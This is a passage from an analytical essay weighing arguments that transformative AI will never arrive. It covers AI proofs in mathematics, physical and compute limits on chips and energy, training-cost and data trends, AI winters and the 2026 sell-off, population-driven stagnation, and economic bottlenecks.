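On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

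This makes Lucas and Penrose's argument matter much less, though it does not refute it on its own terms, since a program that proves the Riemann hypothesis still has a sentence G that it cannot prove. They thought that seeing the truth of G revealed an ability central to mathematics. If a computer can do so much of the work on the most famous problem in mathematics without that ability, then mathematicians either lack it too or seldom need it.

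An older doubt is that machines cannot originate anything. Ada Lovelace wrote this of Charles Babbage's planned computer in 1843. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

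People still contribute to many such results, though sometimes their part is the weaker one. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) describes how researchers reduced a question about an optimization method to a simpler inequality, which an AI then proved. The result fell short of the best possible, and almost all of the shortfall came from the researchers' reduction. They then gave two AI models the whole question. One of them, Gemini, sometimes interpreted it in a way that made it much easier.

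Six weeks before the Riemann proof, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", a token being a word or part of a word. They had reason to distrust the usual tests. OpenAI had audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce the answers from memory. Neither fault can explain the Riemann proof, because no training data contained one and Lean does not accept an argument just because it looks plausible. The prediction seems to be wrong, at least for mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, and that a machine might master it and still fail in a conversation or a business where the rules keep shifting.

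Proving theorems is also intractable in the worst case, so the results show that a worst-case theorem may imply little in practice. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) explains that the same logical system can look intractable on problems chosen to be hard, but much easier on problems that reuse familiar definitions and proof patterns. Human behaviour may be full of such patterns too, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not rule that out.

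None of this counts against Dreyfus's argument about bodily skill, because Claude demonstrated no physical skill. It also doesn't show that anyone could copy a whole human mind.

### "Human-like" and "transformative"

A machine could change the world without being human-like. The formula of van Rooij and colleagues defines a behaviour as correct only if a human might have shown it. AlphaGo Zero's most original moves and a proof 17 million lines long could both count as errors by that standard. A system that surpassed people at everything would therefore do badly on the test.

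An essay arguing that AGI is impossible defined AGI as able to do any intellectual task that a human can do, but then argued as if the word "intellectual" were not there, as its author later admitted in The Hinternet, an online magazine. This let the essay use examples such as small boys who tease their mother by saying "bow" instead of "cow". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows why such shifts matter with a simple theorem. If a system has to do well under every weighting of the tasks, its overall score is its score on its worst task. If teasing counts as a task, a machine that could do all of science but could not tease anyone would score zero.

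Arguments about consciousness also fail to rule out transformative AI. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding a word, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that machines will never have a will or consciousness. Both claims could be true even if machines did most work.

The argument about bodies comes closest to ruling out something transformative AI needs. Karnofsky's detailed definition includes systems that replace human scientists, but much of science involves handling equipment, and many other jobs also require hands. If robots never became good enough, AI might fail both the science test and the jobs test. It could still meet the rough definition, which concerns only effects, by designing experiments for human technicians to carry out. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as very effective in software engineering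 when people carefully review the output.

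## The view that computing, energy and data will run out first

Even if a machine could match human intelligence in principle, building one might take more computing power, energy or data than people can supply. Developers have improved AI largely by spending several times more on it each year, and no budget can grow like that for long. Some researchers conclude that progress will stall before AGI.

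Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The cost of a training run rises by a factor of 3.5 a year and the computing power a dollar buys rises by a factor of 1.49, which together increase compute by a factor of 5.2 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

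Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold. Epoch AI attributes this drop to competition and large gains in efficiency in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Models also need data to learn from, mostly text that people have written.

AI budgets could stop growing just as chips stop getting cheaper, researchers could run out of good ideas, or developers could use up the text available for training.

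### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods of running AI models on less memory, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that the limits are already close. His argument begins with memory.

A chip has to do arithmetic and move data to the circuits that do it. Smaller transistors have made the arithmetic far more efficient. Moving data has improved much less because, as Dettmers puts it, the resources required rise with the square of the distance. For example, large caches, which are stores of memory on the chip, use the same technology as small ones but are slower because they sit further from the arithmetic circuits. Designers could easily fit far more of these circuits onto a chip, but the memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and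 Besiroglu, 2023) lists the energy used by a 16-bit arithmetic operation as about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5, enough for 33 operations.

Dettmers also thinks chip designers have used up the easy gains. By his account, graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features designers could add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. His own research on number formats convinced him that any further change would only trade speed against memory. He expected improvements in connecting chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

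All this rests on a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward takes a multiple of the resources used for the one before. This happens with physical resources because they interfere with each other when concentrated in one place, and with ideas because those in a mature field mostly refine earlier ones, so their benefits overlap. Dettmers gives the example of particle physics, where experiments costing billions have mostly ruled theories out. For years, AI could progress steadily at a roughly steady cost because chips also improved exponentially. Without better chips, the cost has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 Dettmers said scaling had one or two years left.

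He concludes that a superintelligence could not improve itself without limit, because it would face the same rising costs. He also concludes that AGI will not happen, because by his definition it must do physical work as well, and the data to train robots is too expensive to collect. He still expects people to use AI everywhere, much as they use computers.

### A year later

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, who works for the company. Fu points out that large training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, so better software could get much more out of existing hardware. Even reaching 100% would give only a factor of five, which is one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate, and it would be another gain that developers can make only once. Fu also says that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, and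 that the effects of much larger clusters of new chips had not yet appeared.

This second point has held up better. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. The average gain since 2023 is 49% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. Dettmers could answer that part of the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which he counts among the one-time features.

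He had also suggested that AI's abilities might plateau with Google's Gemini. But the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index were still rising in November 2026.

His general rule fits the record much better than his forecast does. The Capabilities Index has risen linearly while training compute has grown exponentially. The index gained 14 points a year as compute grew fivefold annually, so each extra point went with about 12% more compute than the last. But new methods can change how much compute each point takes. Models that do not reason before answering gained only 6 points a year, so reasoning more than doubled the pace, though reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer.

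### What physics allows

The laws of physics do limit computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips constantly erase bits, because most of their circuits turn two inputs into one output without keeping a record of the inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that chips would reach Landauer's bound within 15 to 60 years as they improved.

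Practical chips will use more than the theoretical minimum energy. Ho and colleagues calculate that storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times that minimum, that a simple 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors, and that charging the wires between transistors takes still more energy. Their best estimate is that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. Efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that pace the improvement would take about 21 years.

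Computers can get around Landauer's bound because it applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. Engineers have built small circuits of this kind that waste much less energy, but a whole processor would need a very different design from today's.

The other physical limits are much further away. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates the maximum speed of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all of the kilogram's mass became usable energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An ordinary computer at the time managed about 10¹⁰, about forty orders of magnitude fewer.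 Closing that gap would take about 250 years even if computers kept doubling in speed every two years.

The memory of this "ultimate laptop" would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, so Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of those takes several thousand elementary steps, Lloyd's second computer would be more than 10²⁰ times as fast.

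Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much computing a civilization could ever do. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter eventually moves out of reach, and a civilization could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The expansion also fills space with faint radiation, which sets a lowest practical temperature and so a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over all future time. Starting from a single bit, that allows about 400 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot last more than about 600 years.

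None of these limits prevents AGI. Lloyd, Krauss and Starkman calculated how long exponential growth could continue, and AGI might need only a few more years of it. The brain achieves general intelligence on 20 watts. Dettmers thinks human brains have reached a limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for two larger brains, her own and her baby's. But *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, points out that a machine need not run on 20 watts or fit through a birth canal. If a limit does stop AI, it will have to come from engineering or cost.

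### How long training costs can keep growing

Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record stood at hundreds of millions of dollars. Take $500 million as the starting point. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is $1.2 trillion, or 2,400 times as much. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, the time until one run costs 1% of world output is

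t = ln(2,400) / ln(3.5) = 7.78 / 1.25 = 6.2 years

which means late 2032. The starting figure makes little difference. At $1 billion the date moves forward by about six months.

The growth rate matters more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that these costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Poleg's record has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or close to doubling each year.

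| Yearly growth in cost | Years until one run costs 1% of world output | 10% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6.2 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 2.4 times | 8.9 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| 2 times | 11.2 | 14.6 | 17.9 |

Dettmers is right that the growth has to end, because at any of these rates a single training run would cost more than the world's annual output in under twenty years. But training compute could grow a lot before then. If it kept growing fivefold a year for another 6.2 years, it would rise about 20,000-fold, twice the factor that separates the models of 2020 from those of 2026.

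The slowdown will probably begin well before 2032, because developers also pay for experiments and for running their models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the company's annual bill would reach $1.2 trillion in about two and a half years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the largest runs grow fivefold and so take a growing share of it. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028, an increase of about 2.5 times in 14 months. Epoch AI still thinks the current trends can continue through 2030, although investors could withdraw sooner.

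Energy would limit growth on a similar timescale. H100 chips running at 20% of their top speed and drawing 700 watts each would use about 490 gigawatt-hours to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, which is under 0.002% of the electricity the world generates in a year. A run with 20,000 times as much computing, on chips five times as efficient, would use about 7% of the world's annual electricity, or the output of about 240 one-gigawatt power stations for a year. Building that many stations would be an enormous project and would slow progress considerably, but it is physically possible.

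### Running out of text

Longterm Wiki, summarizing work by Epoch AI, puts the world's stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In *Will scaling work?*, an older essay written as a debate between a sceptic and a believer, the sceptic estimates that reaching AGI by scaling would take 100,000 times more data than exists. The sceptic thinks that reusing text and learning from it more efficiently would not come close to filling that gap, and doubts that models could generate the rest themselves.

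Models now generate much of their own training data. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Dettmers and his team trained programming agents, at first with only 32 GPUs. They take a piece of working software, pick a function at random and tell a model that there is a bug somewhere beyond that function. Usually there is none, but the model makes some other improvement, such as adding a missing check. It then writes a bug report about its change, and a second attempt starts from that report. If the two changes overlap enough, both attempts become training data. A smaller model trained on this data can match or beat the model that produced it on that particular software.

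The method needs a model that is already capable, so it spreads existing ability more than it adds new ability. Mathematics is a better example of adding ability, because a proof checker such as Lean can check any number of new attempts without a person writing anything. The data shortage is more serious where answers are hard to check. For example, Epoch found the models weak at judging whether a research plan is worth pursuing when it tested them on its own staff's tasks. The shortage is worse still in robotics, since each trial takes time in the physical world. A lack of data may well hold back these abilities for longer than it holds back programming, but people and machines keep producing more data.

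### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that growth in machine intelligence will slow down. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers and money.

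Thorstad adds that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous, it would run only ten times faster. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The straight line on the Capabilities Index looks like the same pattern.

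But Thorstad is arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it is quickly many times more intelligent than people, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. Transformative AI requires much less than that. A system that could replace human scientists would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition even if it never improved again. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is a good reason to expect superintelligence to take longer than its advocates think, but it gives little support to the claim that transformative AI will never be built.

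### Doubt about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that about two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the result may not represent the whole field.

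The question was about one route to AGI. Someone who thinks it will fail may expect another to succeed, and the report suggests that one could. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists faults the report found in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no proper memory of past events. Researchers can work on these problems. Even for robots and other AI with bodies, the area where Dettmers is most pessimistic, the report says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance.

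Suppose someone gives current methods a 20% chance of producing AGI, and the same chance to each of ten new approaches that researchers will try over the coming centuries. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all eleven fail is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. Someone who doubts current methods can therefore still be fairly confident that AGI will arrive, though less so if the approaches share some hidden flaw.

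The survey is also from early 2025, and "current approaches" have changed since then. If the models of late 2026 count as scaled-up versions of the 2025 ones, the respondents probably underestimated how far scaling would go. Otherwise, the survey did not cover them.

### Long delays and permanent ceilings

Suppose spending on a single training run reaches 1% of world output and then grows only with the economy, at 3% a year. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, training compute would rise another 10,000-fold in about 21 years. If chips stopped improving, the same increase would take about 310 years. In either case, if the yearly chance of building transformative AI stayed constant at any level above zero, the probability of never building it would be zero.

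Diminishing returns put a level of ability permanently out of reach only if all future gains together fall short of it. Gains that halve each time (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) never add up to more than 2, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually exceed any total. Dettmers's rule sets no limit on total gains, because another step is always possible with more resources. But if AGI were ten steps away, with the first step taking a year and each later step taking twice as long as the one before, AGI would arrive after 1,023 years.

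A shortage of resources would rule out transformative AI forever only if no future algorithm could manage with what is available. Dettmers comes close to claiming this when he calls the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nearly optimal physically. The human brain is a reason to doubt that the transformer's limits determine what AGI needs. It uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years, while a training run the size of Grok 4's uses roughly 90,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because evolution had already done much of the design work, but it suggests that better methods could save a great deal of energy. Researchers could keep looking for them even if the supply of computing power never grew again.

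A long delay would still make it more likely that civilization ends before transformative AI is built. At the 0.1% yearly risk used earlier, the chance of that during a 310-year wait is about 27%.

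## The view that economic limits will stop it

Even if the world has enough chips, electricity and data for transformative AI, somebody has to pay for them. Investors could stop funding it before it arrives. Economic growth, which funds research, could end as discoveries get harder to make and populations shrink. Or very capable AI could arrive but change the economy too little to count as transformative.

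### Two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI falls sharply. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had not delivered what researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Britain then ended its support for AI research at most universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA also cut funding, partly because Congress wanted it to fund work with a direct military use.

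Funding returned with expert systems, programs that applied large numbers of hand-written rules to one narrow job. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one of them, XCON, to work out which components each customer's order needed, and it saved the company tens of millions of dollars. Japan began a large national programme in 1982, and Britain and the United States responded with their own.

The second AI winter began in 1987. Many expert systems ran on specialized computers called Lisp machines, and that market collapsed when ordinary workstations matched their speed at a much lower price. The programs were expensive to maintain, since a new rule could conflict with old ones, and the programs failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. DARPA cut its AI spending again. People usually date the winter's end to about 1993, though many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence"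 in grant applications for years afterwards.

Research continued through both AI winters. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train neural networks. By 1989, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had a network that could read handwritten postcodes. A lack of computing power was the main limit on these methods, and computers kept improving because people bought them for purposes other than AI. That helped the field recover, but it might help less in another winter, because AI companies are now among the chip industry's largest customers.

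### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, which was 11.9% below its October record. The hundred or so large companies in the related Nasdaq-100 lost about $2.3 trillion in value that day (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. Investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the capacity that America expected to add in 2028 (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). By the end of November, chip shares had fallen more than 10% in each of two consecutive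 months for the first time since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

The Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target. The Straits Times's *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia was also late with its quarterly accounts, so some of that day's losses had little to do with the prospects of AI.

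Investors had not abandoned AI, however. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record on the same day. Two days earlier, the main index of chip shares was still up 35.9% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). The Nasdaq fell a total of about 12% from its October record. After March 2000 it fell 78% and did not regain its peak until 2015, but in those fifteen years the number of internet users grew from about 400 million to about 3 billion.

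It is hard to find a financial crash that ended a useful technology for good. British railway shares lost well over half their value after 1845, but the companies still opened thousands of miles of track over the next few years. A crash ruins owners and lenders, but customers still want the product and engineers still know how to make it. New owners can also buy the equipment cheaply, as they did with fibre-optic cable after 2001. AI would benefit less from this, because chips go out of date within a few years while track and cable last for decades.

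A severe crash could still cause a long delay. Developers' spending on training has been growing far faster than chips improve, so a crash would remove the main source of growth in training compute. Suppose it cut training budgets by 90% and they never recovered. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by 49% a year, the remaining tenth of the money would buy the original amount of computing after

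t = ln(10) / ln(1.49) = 2.30 / 0.40 = 5.8 years

This is about as long as each of the two AI winters. If chips improved by only 10% a year because AI companies no longer paid for their development, it would take 24 years. For the crash to stop AI permanently, chips and algorithms would both have to stop improving, and investors would have to keep refusing to fund another attempt, however cheap it became. That could happen if economic growth ended.

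### Harder ideas and fewer people

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research each unit of progress takes in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Thorstad's figures on computer chips show the same pattern in a single industry.

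For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* cites Jones's calculation that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources, including longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. No country can keep doubling the share of its people who do research. Once these sources run out, growth depends mainly on population growth, and the population may soon start to shrink.

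A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, gives 2019 figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Most forecasters had assumed that world population would level off at eight to ten billion, but it would shrink if birth rates everywhere fell to the levels in rich countries. Jones works out how a shrinking population would affect technology.

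In the simpler version of the model, the level of technology A grows at a rate proportional to the population N, because more people have more ideas. Let the growth rate today be g, and let the population shrink at a rate n. After t years the population is exp(−nt) times its present size, so the growth rate has fallen to

g × exp(−nt)

Adding up this growth from now until year t gives

ln(A at year t / A today) = (g/n) × (1 − exp(−nt))

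As t increases, exp(−nt) shrinks to zero and the right-hand side approaches g/n. Technology therefore approaches a final level of

exp(g/n) times today's level

With g at 2% and n at 1%, this is exp(2), or about 7.4. Jones's example sets both at 1%, which gives 2.7. Growth never quite stops, but total future growth is finite, just as a hazard that falls fast enough has a finite sum.

A second version builds in the finding of Bloom and colleagues that ideas get harder to find. With one set of values that Jones takes from their estimates, each doubling of technology makes the next 1% gain eight times as hard to achieve. The final level is then only about 1.9 times today's. (Another set gives about 2.5.)

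| Level of technology (today = 1), with growth of 2% now | After 20 years | After 70 years | After 200 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady population, ideas no harder | 1.5 | 4.1 | 55 | No limit |
| Population falls 1% a year, ideas no harder | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Steady population, ideas get harder | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | No limit |
| Population falls 1% a year, ideas get harder | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

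Harder ideas alone slow technology down a great deal without putting a ceiling on it. The ceiling comes from the falling population.

Whether transformative AI lies above the ceiling depends on how much work it still needs. If the population falls by 1% a year, all future work will add up to what today's population would do in a century. Suppose the yearly chance of building transformative AI is proportional to the population and starts at 1%. Over all future time, the yearly chances add up to 0.01/0.01 = 1, which again makes the chance of "never" 37%. If the yearly chance starts at 5%, the chance of "never" is only 0.7%. A shrinking population could therefore prevent transformative AI without any disaster or ban, but only if it is still far off. These figures also assume that the share of people working on AI stays constant, and recently it has been rising quickly.

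In Jones's model the population eventually vanishes. At a decline of 1% a year, eight billion people would become eight million in about 690 years. Jones says the results are not a forecast and lists ways they could be wrong. For example, groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population, or medicine could reduce deaths so much that low birth rates no longer mattered.

### How long stagnation could last

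In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that technological progress will stall for centuries, for much the same reasons as Jones. But he argues that the stall would probably end, because only one society has to start growing again. As long as many different cultures exist and keep changing, one of them is likely to do so eventually.

The wait would be dangerous. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay where they are. A civilization might stagnate after learning to make terrible weapons but before learning to defend against them. Suppose the chance of a restart is 20% per century, or about 0.22% a year, and the chance that civilization ends is 0.1% a year, the rate used earlier. Civilization would then end before the restart 31% of the time. Stagnation could therefore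 add a good deal to the chance that transformative AI is never built.

Both writers name AI as a possible way out. Jones's equations assume that only people have ideas, and in 2026 that stopped being true, at least in mathematics. AI could remove the ceiling without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems permanently did as much research as a tenth of today's population, growth in the simpler model would never fall below 0.2% a year, and technology would double at least every 350 years. In the harder version, growth would keep slowing, but technology would still have no upper limit.

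This reply assumes that a shrinking population could keep the machines running. The most advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories that sell worldwide, and with a tenth as many customers, those factories might not pay for themselves. But world population is still growing, and the United Nations expects it to peak only in the 2080s. That leaves around 60 years of research in a world with more people than today, with AI already doing part of the work. Population decline on its own therefore seems unlikely to prevent transformative AI.

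### Bottlenecks

Even with plenty of money and researchers, AI might not change the economy much. Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, argued this in a 2023 essay for The Gradient. They note that in the world's leading economy, trend growth in output per person has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam engines, electricity and computers. They would need strong evidence to expect AI to break that record.

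Their main argument comes from the economist William Baumol, who showed in the 1960s that the sectors hardest to improve can hold back the whole economy. In a hypothetical economy, half the workers write essays, half put up buildings, and customers want the two goods in fixed proportions. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast, nearly all the writers can move into construction, but the output of both goods rises to only 1.98 times its old level, because each building takes as much work as before. Thorstad's point about slow components therefore applies to the whole economy. If AI can't speed up a share s of the work, output can rise to at most 1/s times its old level.

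Ramani and Wang point to housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up over a third of the American economy and involve a lot of physical work and regulation. If AI could not speed up these sectors at all, total output could rise at most threefold. Research has bottlenecks too. Even if AI reads all the papers, experiments can go no faster than people can move fluids between test tubes.

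They add that much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. A detailed recipe does not enable a person who has never cooked to make a great dish. A machine would have to learn such things by doing them, which is hard to allow when the task is running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim. Institutions also adopt technology slowly. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades.

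In 2023, investors also seemed to doubt that transformative AI was coming soon. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. In 2023 those rates were low after allowing for inflation. Xinhua reports that the yield on ten-year American government bonds had reached about 5% by December 2026, but this figure includes compensation for inflation, and investors also expected the central bank to raise rates that month. It is hard to tell how much of the yield, if any, reflects expectations about AI.

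Under the bottleneck argument, if AI could do everything except a tenth of the work, output could still rise up to tenfold, which is roughly what the richest countries have achieved since 1800. Bottlenecks would therefore prevent transformative AI forever only if AI could never do a large part of the work. Ramani and Wang's examples mostly concern robots, tacit skills and regulation, all of which can change. They mean their essay to temper expectations, and it does not rule out explosive growth.

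They also respond to the common claim that AI will soon automate AI research and then remove the other obstacles. They argue that automating research faces many of the same obstacles, so people might have to overcome those obstacles before they could build an AI to do it for them. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because AI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture without first mastering physical work such as bricklaying. Still, the models' poor judgement in Epoch's tests suggests that some of the research bottlenecks remain.

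### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a slower route by which AI could change the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They divide the process into three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and firms.

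The main historical example for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The need for safety slows adoption further. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely learn by trial and error, as a game-playing program can.

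AI has spread quickly by some measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88% of the organizations it surveyed used AI in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much they used it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Stanford HAI likewise reports that organizations are still at an early stage with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

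The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks these limits will soon stop mattering. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and become capable enough to get past the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the obstacles lie outside the AI itself, so a better design does not shorten a drug trial or reform an air traffic control system that still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. They seem right about how long such things take. But a more capable system might need fewer trials, and the companies that adopt it would put pressure on those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

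In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it does today, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, the second prediction has probably failed already. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In the long run, though, they thought AI could automate most mental work, as the industrial revolution automated most physical work.

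That is very close to Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about speed and about superintelligence, but both sides expect AI to change the economy. Ramani and Wang also say that AI might turn out like the steam engine, which helped bring about the industrial revolution. Growth can transform an economy without breaking the 3% record, since an economy growing at 2% a year becomes seven times as large in a century.

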